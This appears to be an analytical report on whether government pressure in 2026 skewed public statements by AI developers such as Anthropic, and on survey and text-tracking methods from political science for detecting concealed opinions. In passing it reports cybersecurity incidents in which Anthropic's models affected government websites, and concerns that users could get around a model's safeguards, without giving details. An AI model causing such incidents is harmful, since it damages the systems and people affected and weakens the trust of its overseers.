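Other developers who agree with the appeals court will think they can criticise the government as long as they sign its contracts, while those who agree with Lin will think criticism itself is risky. Even a modest chance that Lin is right gives a cautious executive a reason to keep quiet.

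### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 the government acted against Anthropic again, this time through export controls. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to the company's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those on its own staff. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's announcement, in which Anthropic said that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying, and that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

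Two days later, a senior official gave a different account, blaming the export controls on Anthropic's reaction to concerns about vulnerabilities in Fable 5 (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Semafor likewise reported that Anthropic had dismissed White House warnings that users could get around the model's safeguards. Both accounts could be true, since officials may have explained their worry in conversation and left it out of the letter.

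Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, described the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) identified the problem as the government's power to shut the company down. Anthropic's staff hurried to Washington. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review.

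Other developers should draw different lessons from this depending on whose account they believe. If the official was right, the government punished a company for being too quick to say that its safeguards were fine, and they have a reason to be more careful about such claims, which would make their statements about safeguards more reliable. A developer that believes Anthropic might conclude that officials can shut down a product over a weakness they won't describe, and that it would be foolish to let officials learn of any weakness, which would make its statements less reliable.

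Anthropic continued to report its failures. In July, within weeks of getting its models back, it disclosed several cybersecurity incidents involving them.

### The unpublished testing framework

Also in June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, asking developers to show the government powerful new models before releasing them. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported in August that the voluntary testing framework was complete. A month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House still had not published it.

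Senators and a nonprofit tried to find out what the framework contained. In August, Sen. Warner's office announced a letter from five Democratic senators asking about the standards for judging whether a model threatens national security (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages in September, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

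The secrecy makes it harder to interpret what a developer says about a new model. The regulator in the Crawford and Sobel example could correct for the developer's bias because she knew its size and direction. Outsiders know neither in this case because they cannot tell whether a high score on a hacking test would delay a release or help win a government contract. In October Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal asked the administration which capabilities the tests cover, which benchmarks they use and what happens when a model fails. Readers would need these answers to know which way to adjust a developer's claims.

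Their letter also describes developers pressing the government. 李 reports in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑"大厂"影响特朗普AI政策*, published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that a May draft would have required a 60-day government assessment followed by 75 days of testing with a limited group of users, and would have let officials block a model. The senators, relying on press reports, wrote that the scheme became voluntary after executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, and that the testing window then shrank to 30 days after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI took their concerns to Trump. Companies that can change a rule through private lobbying have less need to slant their public statements to avoid it.

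### Too much alarm, too little disclosure

In the second half of 2026 the complaints turned to how much AI executives talk. On 15 August Amodei answered critics who said his warnings had fed a public backlash against AI. According to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026), he conceded that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises and endorsed a central regulator modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that Sacks dismissed this as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences.

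Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, went further on 5 October in a letter to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Stan (2026) summarises the letter in *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei*. Moreno asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning them that its product might lead to their extinction. As evidence, he cited Hubinger's estimate, Amodei's 25%, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September. He wanted Amodei to talk about national security instead. Throughout the letter, he called AI "super intelligence", the name Trump had ordered federal agencies to adopt.

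Curi (2026) found in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Moreno was not alone. Lawmakers and White House advisers told her that AI leaders had become a political liability. Some complained that executives alternate between promising prosperity and warning of doom, occasionally in the same appearance. Even officials who favour AI wished that AI founders would talk less and build safe products.

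Officials also accused Anthropic of saying too little. Amodei had met Trump in late September without mentioning safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials about the incidents on 8 October and published a blog post the following evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete, and that it was helping a federal task force develop a process for reporting incidents. Curi also reports that AI companies do not find the administration's process straightforward, and that Anthropic and OpenAI face a developing Federal Trade Commission investigation.

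A company could satisfy both complaints by making fewer predictions and reporting incidents faster. But a report that an AI model has interfered with government websites alarms people at least as much as a chief executive's forecast, so the two complaints are hard to separate in practice. The dispute over dates also shows how little an outsider can infer from a delay, since a company that finishes its investigation before speaking may publish on the same day as one that waits for a convenient moment.

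Other lawmakers want the companies to express more alarm, or at least to disclose more information. In September Rep. Casar's office (2026) told Anthropic that its answers about the July incidents were insufficient. Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg pause AI development altogether, and warned that the Senate would act if they did not. In his letter, Sanders held the companies to their past statements, including OpenAI's that it would "halt further development" of any model with "critical" capabilities until strong safeguards were in place.

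Sanders and Moreno want opposite things, but each quotes what AI companies or their staff have said and uses it against them. An executive who reads both letters might reasonably decide to make fewer promises and stop giving percentages. Public statements would then contain less information, even if no one lied.

### China and South Korea

Chinese officials rarely argue with developers in public, so the evidence from China consists mostly of press reports based on unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travel to the United States. Officials feared that the travelers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that Washington might detain one of them as a bargaining chip. Those who went anyway had to report their plans in advance and brief the authorities when they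 returned. Such advice reduces what foreigners hear from Chinese researchers, but it doesn't necessarily change what those researchers say at home.

Beijing has also pressed companies to buy Chinese chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's processors instead of Nvidia's. A month later it reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. A developer under this pressure has a reason to announce that it trained a model on Huawei chips and to keep quiet about any Nvidia chips it still needs.

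Nevertheless, some Chinese executives have been frank about lagging behind. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the American ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Bloomberg reported that at a Beijing conference in January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American developers within three to five years at 20% or less. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said that the gap with the United States might be widening.

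These remarks count against the idea that Chinese developers must always boast. Tang's company had listed its shares in Hong Kong that same week, an awkward time to tell investors that it might be falling behind. But an executive who says he lacks chips is also making a case for subsidies or for permission to import them. We can't assume that such a remark goes against the speaker's interests without considering who else was listening.

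South Korea pays companies to build national models, which gives them a reason to claim that they built the models themselves. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to develop these models and gave them access to computing power and data. Staying in the programme depended partly on having built the model independently. In January 2026 the ministry dropped two teams, and said that one of them, Naver Cloud, had not met the standard of independence. Naver had used a ready-made component from Alibaba's Qwen to process images. Outside engineers had spotted the similarity, which they could check because Naver had published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Naver then acknowledged the borrowing and defended it as a sensible engineering choice.

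### What the episodes can support

The American episodes do not push developers in one direction.

| What officials wanted | What became costlier to say | What became more rewarding to say |
|---|---|---|
| Less frightening talk (Sacks, Moreno) | That the chance of catastrophe is high | That AI will bring prosperity and security |
| All lawful military uses (Hegseth) | That a model is too unreliable for some tasks | That a model is ready for anything |
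| More attention to weak safeguards (the official who explained the June directive) | That a reported weakness doesn't matter | That the company is fixing it |
| Faster incident reports (White House officials) | Nothing, while a review continues | Something early, even if incomplete |
| A pause (Sanders) | That a model has reached a critical level | That it remains below that level |

The episodes are dated, however, so it is possible to test whether developers' statements changed after them. If Anthropic's descriptions of its safeguards became more guarded after 12 June 2026, for example, the directive would be a plausible reason, but not if they had already become more guarded in April.

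None of the episodes shows that anyone said something they did not believe. Showing that would require evidence of what the person believed as well as what they said. The leaked message to Anthropic's staff comes closest to such evidence, but it was about a different subject.

AI developers and their staff continued to warn publicly about danger through 2026, contrary to the simplest theory of suppression, which predicts that penalties would have made warnings rarer after February and rarer still after June. In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the government for tools to slow AI down if necessary, as Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that technology executives were urgently calling for regulation in September. Hubinger's post and Amodei's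 warning about swarms of agents appeared the same month.

Pressure could still have had subtler effects. An executive who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% but says 25% is still giving a strong warning. In the notation used earlier, the warnings show that S remained high, which is compatible with a P of zero or minus 15. Warnings may also have grown because the models became more powerful, hiding a reduction that pressure caused. Some warnings may have had other motives. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that the real reason Anthropic and OpenAI talk of slowing down could be how fast they spend their investors' money.

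The record is also biased towards those who speak out, because a company that kept quiet from the start gave the government no criticism to punish. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who "have never raised" such concerns. Those vendors may have thought their models fit for autonomous weapons, or they may have had doubts and kept them to themselves. Their silence looks the same in both cases, so pressure that succeeded in keeping a company quiet would be the hardest to detect.

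Comparing Anthropic with a developer that the government left alone would miss any effect the punishment had on both. If Anthropic's warnings became milder after February and OpenAI's did not, the difference would be a rough estimate of the punishment's effect. However, OpenAI was watching, and if Lin is right that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, they meant the punishment to affect the other developers as well.

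## Surveys that compare open and protected answers

An outsider could investigate whether the Pentagon's quieter vendors have private doubts about their models by asking the vendors' employees the same question both openly and with some protection. Political scientists have worked on this problem for decades, mostly with people in authoritarian states who tell pollsters they support the president. The difference between a group's open and protected answers is its public-private gap. Sensitivity bias is the error in the open answers caused by people's worry about who will learn what they said.

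### How a list hides an answer

Political scientists who need to ask a sensitive question mostly use the list experiment, in which people report how many statements they agree with but not which ones. Suppose that an outside pollster surveys 1,000 employees of an AI developer (all the numbers are invented). A randomly chosen half, the control group, see four harmless statements:

- I work best in the morning.
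- I would rather read a book than watch a film.
- I enjoy speaking to large audiences.
- I prefer working from home.

The other half, the treatment group, see the same four and a fifth: "My employer's public statements understate the danger of its models."

| Statements agreed with | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group (500 people) | 35 | 140 | 180 | 130 | 15 | – | 1.90 |
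| Treatment group (500 people) | 25 | 108 | 168 | 145 | 49 | 5 | 2.20 |

The treatment group agreed with 0.30 more statements on average. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, apart from chance differences, so the pollster attributes the extra 0.30 to the fifth statement and estimates that 30% of the staff agree with it. If only 18% agree when the pollster asks directly, the public-private gap is 12 percentage points.

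The five people who answered 5 revealed that they agreed with every statement on the list, whereas an answer of 2 doesn't show which statements an employee agreed with. Employees who foresee this may answer 4 instead of 5, which lowers the estimate. Researchers try to prevent this by choosing harmless statements that few people would agree with together, such as "I work best in the morning" and "I work best late at night". Statements about tastes are also safer than statements about facts that an employer could look up.

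The protection costs a lot of precision. Only half the sample see the sensitive statement, and their views on it are mixed up with their views on books and mornings. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1 (roughly true here) and each group has n people, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(1/n + 1/n)

For n = 500, the margin of error is 0.124, or about 12 points either way. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 42%, and the 12-point gap could be due to chance.

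### The Castro test in Russia

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's popularity real?*, used list experiments in early 2015 to check whether Russians meant it when they told pollsters they supported Vladimir Putin. In the January survey, people who saw a list of three other politicians supported 1.11 of them on average, while people whose list also included Putin supported 1.92. The difference between these averages puts his support at 81%, compared with 86% when people were asked directly. That gap was small enough to be due to chance, so his popularity seemed to be mostly real.

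The same researchers ran surveys again in late 2020, after the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and got an apparently very different result. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) reports that 63% of Russians said in March 2021 that they supported Putin, while the list estimate was 40%. Across the surveys of 2020 and 2021, the gap ranged from 9 to 23 points. Repression had increased, but these gaps alone don't show that fear had too.

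However, they had also run a list with Fidel Castro's name, which few Russians had any reason to be nervous about. Castro's support fell from 56% to 34%, about as much as Putin's. Support for Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader who died in 1982, also fell by 22 points. Frye and colleagues attribute this to artificial deflation, a tendency to undercount that gets worse as a list gets longer. The list with the extra name therefore produces too low a count, whoever is added. They write that without the Castro test they might have made "very strong – and potentially very wrong – claims".

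Frye and colleagues find it more plausible that the lists were faulty than that fear explains Putin's lower figure. They think he was roughly as popular as the polls suggested, although they can't rule out some falsification. For fear to be the explanation, Russians would have to have felt about as much pressure to admire Castro and Brezhnev as to admire Putin. They would also have to have felt free to admit supporting Navalny, whose support was much the same by either method just after his arrest. In June 2022 the researchers tried again with everyday statements in place of the other politicians, much like the invented survey above, but the problem got worse. Support was lower with the lists than with direct questions by 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro.

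Artificial deflation makes agreement with any statement look rarer than it is, so the wording of a staff survey matters a great deal. If the statement is that the employer understates danger, deflation would hide some of the worried employees, and the true gap would probably be larger than the measured one. If the statement were "My employer's public statements about danger are accurate", the same error would make sincere employees look like liars.

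A pollster could check for undercounting by putting two opposite statements on separate lists, such as "The chance of an AI catastrophe is above 10%" and "The chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% or lower". Everyone with an opinion holds one of these views, so the two estimates should add up to about 100%. If they came to 30% and 50%, undercounting would be the likely reason for the missing 20 points. The check needs roughly twice as many people, which a pollster surveying only one company may not have.

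### Fear or carelessness in China

The gap in China looks larger. Three political scientists ran online surveys of about 2,000 people each there in June and November 2020. Over 90% of respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but the list estimates were between 50% and 70%. On the question that named Xi Jinping, support fell from about 95% to between 65% and 70%. The researchers regard the list figures as upper limits, because people who suspect that the state monitors their internet connection may not trust a list either.

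Undercounting, a concern raised by the Russian results, cannot explain all the differences between the direct and list answers in China. It can only lower a figure, and on one question the list figure was higher. When asked directly, only 8% of the people who said they would not protest against the government gave fear of the consequences as the reason. On the list, nearly 40% of all respondents agreed that fear kept them from protesting.

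Careless answering could widen the gap. People who pick a number at random average 1.5 on a list of three statements and 2 on a list of four, so they add half a point to the difference, as if half of them agreed with the sensitive statement. Their answers make common views look rarer and rare views look more common, which is the pattern in the Chinese data. The researchers had some protection against this because they concentrated on people who took between 5 and 25 minutes over the survey, and their results hardly changed when they excluded inattentive respondents. Fear is probably the better explanation for much of the gap, but the size of the gap is uncertain. One earlier list experiment in China found no gap, and another found one of 5 to 14 points.

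### How large the bias usually is

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, tried to collect every list experiment carried out by the end of 2017. They compared the list with a direct question in 264 cases and found that the bias was usually smaller than 10 points. People underreported selling their votes by about 8 points on average. To the researchers' surprise, people seemed fairly honest about their prejudices. The average bias was largest for support for authoritarian regimes. *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* puts it at 14.2 points, with about half of such cases likely to fall between 4.5 and 23.9 points.

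These averages aren't certain. They include the four Russian experiments from 2015 and, no doubt, others that nobody checked with a test like the one using Castro. Several scholars told Blair and his co-authors that they had "not found anything" with a list and had never published the results, which would make the average bias look larger than it is. Many of the experiments were also too small for a list to be worth using. According to the errata, a list with 1,000 respondents is likely to be closer to the truth than a direct question only if the bias exceeds 5.6 points. By a similar standard, a direct question would have done better in 98 of the 264 cases.

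Blair and colleagues also argue that a person gives a biased answer only if she has some audience in mind, thinks that it could learn her answer, thinks she knows which answer it prefers, and expects bad consequences if she gives a different one. They mention employers as one audience that people fear.

An engineer answering her own company's survey can easily imagine who might see her answer and how. She may not know which answer they would prefer, at least when the audience is the government, because American politicians have asked developers for both less alarm and more. If some employees understate their worries to please one audience and others exaggerate them to please another, the errors could cancel out, leaving no average gap between open and protected answers even though many people misreported.

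Comparing subgroups, such as safety researchers and sales staff, would help in principle. But Blair and colleagues calculate that even a list experiment with 2,000 people can reliably detect a difference between two groups only if it exceeds 20 percentage points.

List experiments also can't detect self-deception, because they hide a person's answer only from other people. A researcher who joined a developer to make AI safer, and who would be miserable if she concluded that she was making it more dangerous, might give the same reassuring answer however well the survey hid it.

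### A purge in the middle of a survey

List experiments need a pollster who can ask about the sensitive subject. In China politically sensitive subjects are almost always off limits, so Jiang and Yang (2016), in *Lying or Believing?*, used a national survey that happened to be under way when the Communist Party dismissed Chen Liangyu, its popular chief in Shanghai. Chinese television announced the dismissal on 25 September 2006 and said the Party had accused him of corruption. Most of the foreign press saw the dismissal as a power struggle. The survey's interviewers had questioned 119 people in Shanghai before the announcement, and they questioned another 281 after it.

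Jiang and Yang picked three questions from the survey on which a disloyal answer might be risky, including whether "following the government can never be wrong". They picked three more with no obviously loyal answer: how happy people were, whether the courts always agree with the government on major cases, and who had gained most in the past ten years. To account for nationwide changes, they compared Shanghai with provinces where interviews also took place before and after the announcement.

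After the purge, people in Shanghai expressed more support for the government, by as much as 35% of a standard deviation. But their scores on the indirect questions, which Jiang and Yang treat as a measure of actual support, fell by 50 to 60% of a standard deviation. After the announcement, people also praised the government more to older interviewers than to younger ones, perhaps because they took the older ones for officials. The interviewer's age had made no clear difference before the announcement, which is good evidence that people gave at least some of the praise because of who was interviewing them.

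Falsification was strongest among the wealthy, the highly educated, frequent internet users and public employees, as Jiang and Yang had expected. They argue that people falsify their answers only if they have outside information that makes them doubt the official story and something to lose by saying so. Many employees of AI developers have such information and could lose something by voicing their doubts.

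In an earlier draft, Jiang and Yang (2015) also found that Shanghai residents' reported trust in the central government and the Party fell sharply between two later surveys, taken a year apart. Jiang and Yang think people had become less afraid to complain, but people may simply have come to trust the government less.

The design depends on its indirect questions, and two of them look weak. In the appendix to *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism*, Baik and Shen sorted the same 400 people into groups with similar patterns of answers. Neither the happiness question nor the one about the courts separated the government's supporters from everybody else, and before the purge the non-supporters were, if anything, slightly happier. The fall in "actual support" may therefore partly reflect the sadness of people who had lost a local leader they liked. Baik and Shen still found signs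 of falsification in the answers of 75 of the 400. Some people in Shanghai probably did hide their views, but the size of Jiang and Yang's gap is unreliable.

A developer, or a pollster with access to its staff, could set up the same comparison on purpose. Questioning a different random twelfth of the staff every month would provide answers from before and after any surprise, such as the export-control directive of June 2026. Good indirect questions would be hard to find. An engineer's answer about whether she would advise a friend to join the company might reflect her worry about its models, or only her opinion of the pay. A surprise can also change people's actual opinions. An engineer who learned in June that officials had found a weakness in Fable 5 might sincerely have thought less of its safeguards.

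### People who skip the question

Some people who don't want to say what they think will skip a question rather than lie. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (Shen and Truex, 2020) measures this in 199 national samples from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. Its index is the rate at which people didn't answer three questions about their government (confidence in it, democracy and human rights) minus the rate for three neutral questions of similar difficulty, such as how satisfied they were with their lives. The subtraction allows for people who skip questions because they have no opinion. If 6% skip the political questions and 2% skip the neutral ones, the index is 0.04.

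The average was 0.022 in authoritarian countries and 0.014 in full democracies, a difference of less than one answer in a hundred. China had some of the highest scores, but most authoritarian countries scored much like democracies. Countries where the ruler had to win some kind of election scored 2 to 4 points lower than other authoritarian countries. Countries with more repressive governments did not clearly score higher, although the harshest governments don't let pollsters in.

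Shen and Truex see this as a reason to doubt that people under authoritarian rule are widely faking support. But a frightened person may think that "don't know" sounds disloyal and offer praise instead, which a count of missing answers would not detect. Shen and Truex's own Chinese results may reflect this. The people who skipped political questions most often were the less educated, the lower classes and those outside the Party, whereas Jiang and Yang found the most falsification among the educated and the well-off. Shen and Truex suggest that different groups respond to different events. People with a lot to lose may instead prefer giving a false answer to conspicuously giving none.

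Anyone who has already surveyed AI staff could calculate the index from the existing data at almost no cost. It is also fairly precise. If 1,334 people take part and 6% skip a question, the margin of error is about 1 percentage point. But the index wouldn't show what the people who skipped the question believe, and it would miss employees who ignored the survey.

### What a public answer still reveals

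The experiment closest to the situation of AI staff took place on college campuses in California. *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (Braghieri, 2024) compared what students said about sensitive social and political questions in private and in public. The registration for a 2023 round, *PC 3* (Braghieri, 2023), describes the private condition, in which the researchers told a random half of the students that about 200 others would see only the combined results, and that nobody, not even the research team, would match up individual answers.

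According to Orlando's *Political opinions under pressure*, Braghieri found that students expressed different views in public than in private, and that their public statements were 30 to 50% less informative than their private ones.

This loss matters separately from the average gap, and it is greatest when pressure affects some people but not others. Suppose that 50 of 100 engineers think a model is dangerous, and all 50 say so in private but only 25 say so in public. A reader who knows the size of the gap can correct the total from 25 to 50, but can't tell which 25 of the 75 engineers who publicly call the model safe think otherwise. Each reassurance therefore has a one-in-three chance of being insincere. If all 100 engineers had instead understated their estimates of the risk by exactly 10 points, the reader could have corrected every statement.

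An earlier version of the paper, Braghieri (2021), reports that audiences only partly allow for the pressure on speakers, which adds to the loss of information. The students in these experiments were worried about what other students would think of them, but had no jobs or government contracts at stake. An AI employee with more at stake might misreport more than they did, though she might also be braver about a subject she knows well.

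### What surveys of AI staff have found

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of Anthropic's August 2026 survey of its own employees with answers from US adults. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults.

| | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
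| Think that by 2030 AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job | over half | 5% (workers) |
| Say a task suited to AI takes a quarter of the time or less with it | 59% | 26% (those who use AI at work) |

The survey suggests that most insiders believe the large claims their company makes about capability, but the results don't measure a public-private gap, because staff answered under only one condition. Staff had some reason to sound optimistic, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time and they could guess that the results would be widely reported. The Chinese technology site IT之家 covered them in *Anthropic内部调查* (2026) the day after publication. But even if staff exaggerated by 14 points, the average bias in surveys of support for authoritarian regimes, 77% would still sincerely expect a Nobel-level discovery, about twice the figure for the public.

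According to the Korean summary, the two groups largely agreed about what AI can do today, and the researchers attribute their different expectations to different experiences of using AI. That seems a more likely explanation than pressure, because an employee who privately expected slower progress would have risked little by choosing a different answer.

The danger of AI is a more sensitive subject, and none of the study's four key findings concerns it. A survey on that subject by the company would be harder to believe, whatever it found, because staff would be telling their employer whether they thought its product might kill people. Employees who doubted the promise of confidentiality would have reason to be careful.

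Pew Research Center, an independent pollster, avoids part of this problem. It surveyed American adults and AI experts and found the experts far more optimistic than the public. Like Anthropic's figures, Pew's compare two different groups, so they can't show whether the experts are as optimistic in private as in public.

### How many employees it would take

A list experiment on AI staff would be short of respondents. The table gives margins of error in percentage points, again assuming that the counts have a standard deviation of 1. Blair and colleagues recommend a double list experiment, which halves the variance by having everybody answer two lists and see the sensitive statement on one of them.

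| People who answer | Direct question | Single list | Double list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | ±6 | ±23 | ±16 |
| 1,000 | ±3 | ±12 | ±9 |
| 1,334 (Anthropic's survey) | ±3 | ±11 | ±8 |
| 6,140 | ±1 | ±5 | ±4 |

A margin of 5 points requires about 3,070 people in each group, or 6,140 in all, more than four times as many as answered Anthropic's survey. Google and Meta employ far more people than that, but most sell advertising or maintain products and know nothing unpublished about the most advanced models. Pooling the staff of several developers would give a larger sample, but the results would describe only the industry's average employee.

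If every employee answered, a direct question would have no sampling error, but a list would still have most of its error, because chance decides who sees the sensitive statement.

Blair and colleagues calculate that the gap between open and protected answers must exceed 16 points for a survey of 1,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A staff survey of that size could therefore easily miss a gap as large as the average one for support of authoritarian regimes. Finding no significant gap would not show that employees speak freely.

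Braghieri's design needs far fewer people. A pollster asks a yes-or-no question directly, telling half of the employees that their answers are anonymous and the other half that their names will appear beside their answers. About 770 people in each group are enough for a 5-point margin of error, so Anthropic's 1,334 respondents would almost have been enough. The method depends more than a list experiment does on employees believing the promise of anonymity. It would help if an outside body collected the answers and never recorded the names of the anonymous half.

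The gap between named and anonymous answers would combine all the pressure from colleagues, managers, investors and the government, so it would measure P and C together, in the earlier notation. To separate them, the pollster could tell some employees that their managers would see their answers and others that a federal agency would. With 1,334 people split equally among these two groups and an anonymous one, the margin of error for the difference between any two groups would be about 7 points. But it would be hard to justify sending a government the names of employees with unwelcome opinions, and pretending to do so would damage trust in the next survey. It would be safer to ask employees how they would answer an official, though their predictions may not match what they would really do.

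All these designs measure the average of a group, but a developer's most important public statements come from a handful of executives. A list experiment could not protect the answers of ten people and still produce a useful estimate. With five people in each group, the margin of error would be about 124 percentage points.

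## Finding silence and deletion in published text

Anyone can save what a developer publishes and check later whether it has changed, without needing employees to agree to a survey. Political scientists developed this method on Chinese social media, where they looked for deleted posts.

### Posts that censors delete

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors had read them, then checked repeatedly whether each post was still there. They could do this because their software worked faster than the censors, who read posts by hand and made most deletions within 24 hours. The team gathered 3,674,698 posts on 85 topics, ranging from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to an online game, and analysed a random 127,283 of them.

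Censors removed about 13% of posts overall. The deletion rate was 24% for topics that the researchers had rated highly sensitive, 17% for the middle group and 16% for the least sensitive. The event people were reacting to mattered much more than the topic. The researchers found 87 sudden surges in posting and identified the event behind each. When the event was a protest, or something else that might bring people together outside government control, the deletion rate rose by 27 percentage points on average. It fell slightly during surges about government policy or other news.

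Criticising the government did not measurably change a post's chance of being removed. During three events of the first kind, censors removed about 80% of posts, whether they attacked the government or supported it. During three policy controversies, they removed about 10% of posts, again regardless of which side they took. They also deleted many posts about a rush to buy salt, which began with a rumour that the iodine in salt protected people from radiation. The main exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors themselves, which censors removed at a high rate all the time.

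These figures leave out posts that never appeared, since many sites hold submissions for review before publishing them. In 2013 the same team therefore wrote 1,200 posts and submitted them to 100 sites, choosing at random which account would post what. King, Pan and Roberts (2014) report in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* that writing about a collective-action event raised the chance of censorship by 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Whether a post supported or opposed the government again had no clear effect. The sites' software held back 40% of the posts for review, and 63% of those never appeared. This software mostly matched keywords, and if anything it stopped more posts that praised the government than posts that criticised it, because both contained the same words. Anyone who counts words in AI developers' documents will face the same problem.

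King and colleagues acknowledge that their method of collecting posts misses self-censorship. Suppose 100 people want to write about a strike, but 60 are too frightened, and censors delete 10 of the 40 posts the others write. The deletion rate is 25%, but 70 of the 100 opinions are missing. A low deletion rate could mean that censors tolerate a subject or that people know to avoid it. The second possibility matters more for American AI developers, because their own staff decide what to publish and take down.

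### Grants and papers after January 2025

To detect what authors leave out because of political pressure, a researcher has to estimate what they would have written without it. The change of US government in January 2025 made this easier than usual. The new administration objected to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, and its agencies began screening documents for words such as "equity" and "women".

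The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, publishes a summary of each grant every year. Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, compared the 2024 and 2025 summaries of the same projects. Of 5,461 summaries that contained a flagged term in 2024, 39.7% contained none a year later. The figure was 0.08% the year before, so ordinary rewriting can't explain the change. Whoever edited the summaries also paid attention to meaning, since only 2.4% of summaries lost their flagged terms when all of those terms were used innocently, as in "a minority of cells".

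This was at most partly self-censorship. In March 2025 the NIH told its staff to ask for a version without DEI language before releasing money to projects that did not support DEI activities. Xie and colleagues could not see who made each edit.

It is also uncertain when the wording changed. A BMJ Group press release describes another study, of 17,701 new NIH grants, in which the rate of diversity-related words fell from 11.11 to 5.42 per thousand between October and November 2024. Trump won the election in November but did not take office until January, so applicants or officials may have anticipated the new policy. But Xie and colleagues found that 22.8% of the flagged summaries issued before he took office had changed, compared with 0.8% of the others, which suggests that somebody revised them after issue. A researcher who downloads a summary dated November 2024 may therefore be reading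 an edit from the following spring, and could only find out by comparing it with a copy saved in November.

Economists' working papers come closer to pure self-censorship, because the government does not directly control what they contain. In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) collected 28,081 papers released between January 2020 and June 2026. They divided the American papers by whether at least half of the authors worked at universities that depended heavily on federal research money. Before 2025, the share of papers with flagged words about gender, race or the environment in their abstracts had followed similar trends in both groups. Afterwards, that share fell by 2.5 percentage points in the group that depended more on federal money, relative to the other. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

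That would be a sizeable effect, since only about 11% of papers used such words in this way. The result held when Rohner and colleagues left out papers that acknowledged federal funding, which suggests the cause was caution rather than lost grants. About half of the fall came from papers whose main question concerned gender, race or the environment, so some economists may have changed their subjects as well as their vocabulary. But when the researchers classified authors by their own university instead of their team's, the estimate shrank to 1.2 points and could easily have been due to chance. The evidence for self-censorship is suggestive. The study cannot measure how much economists were holding back before 2025, or any caution that both groups adopted equally.

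### What companies cut from their annual reports

Company filings changed more. Goudy, Piens and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving DEI Disclosure Practices in SEC Filings*, examined the annual reports of 411 large American companies in the S&P 500. The share using "DEI" or a similar term fell from 90% in 2024 to 34% in early 2025, but 78% still disclosed something about diversity. Many had renamed their programmes, and Goudy and colleagues counted more than 30 phrases in use, such as "Belonging and Culture".

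ESG Dive reports a similar pattern in findings from the Conference Board, a business research group. Use of "DEI" in S&P 500 filings fell by 68%, while the share of companies saying that a board committee oversaw the subject rose from 72% to 79%. Many companies were describing the work differently, so counting only the acronym would have wrongly suggested that they were abandoning it.

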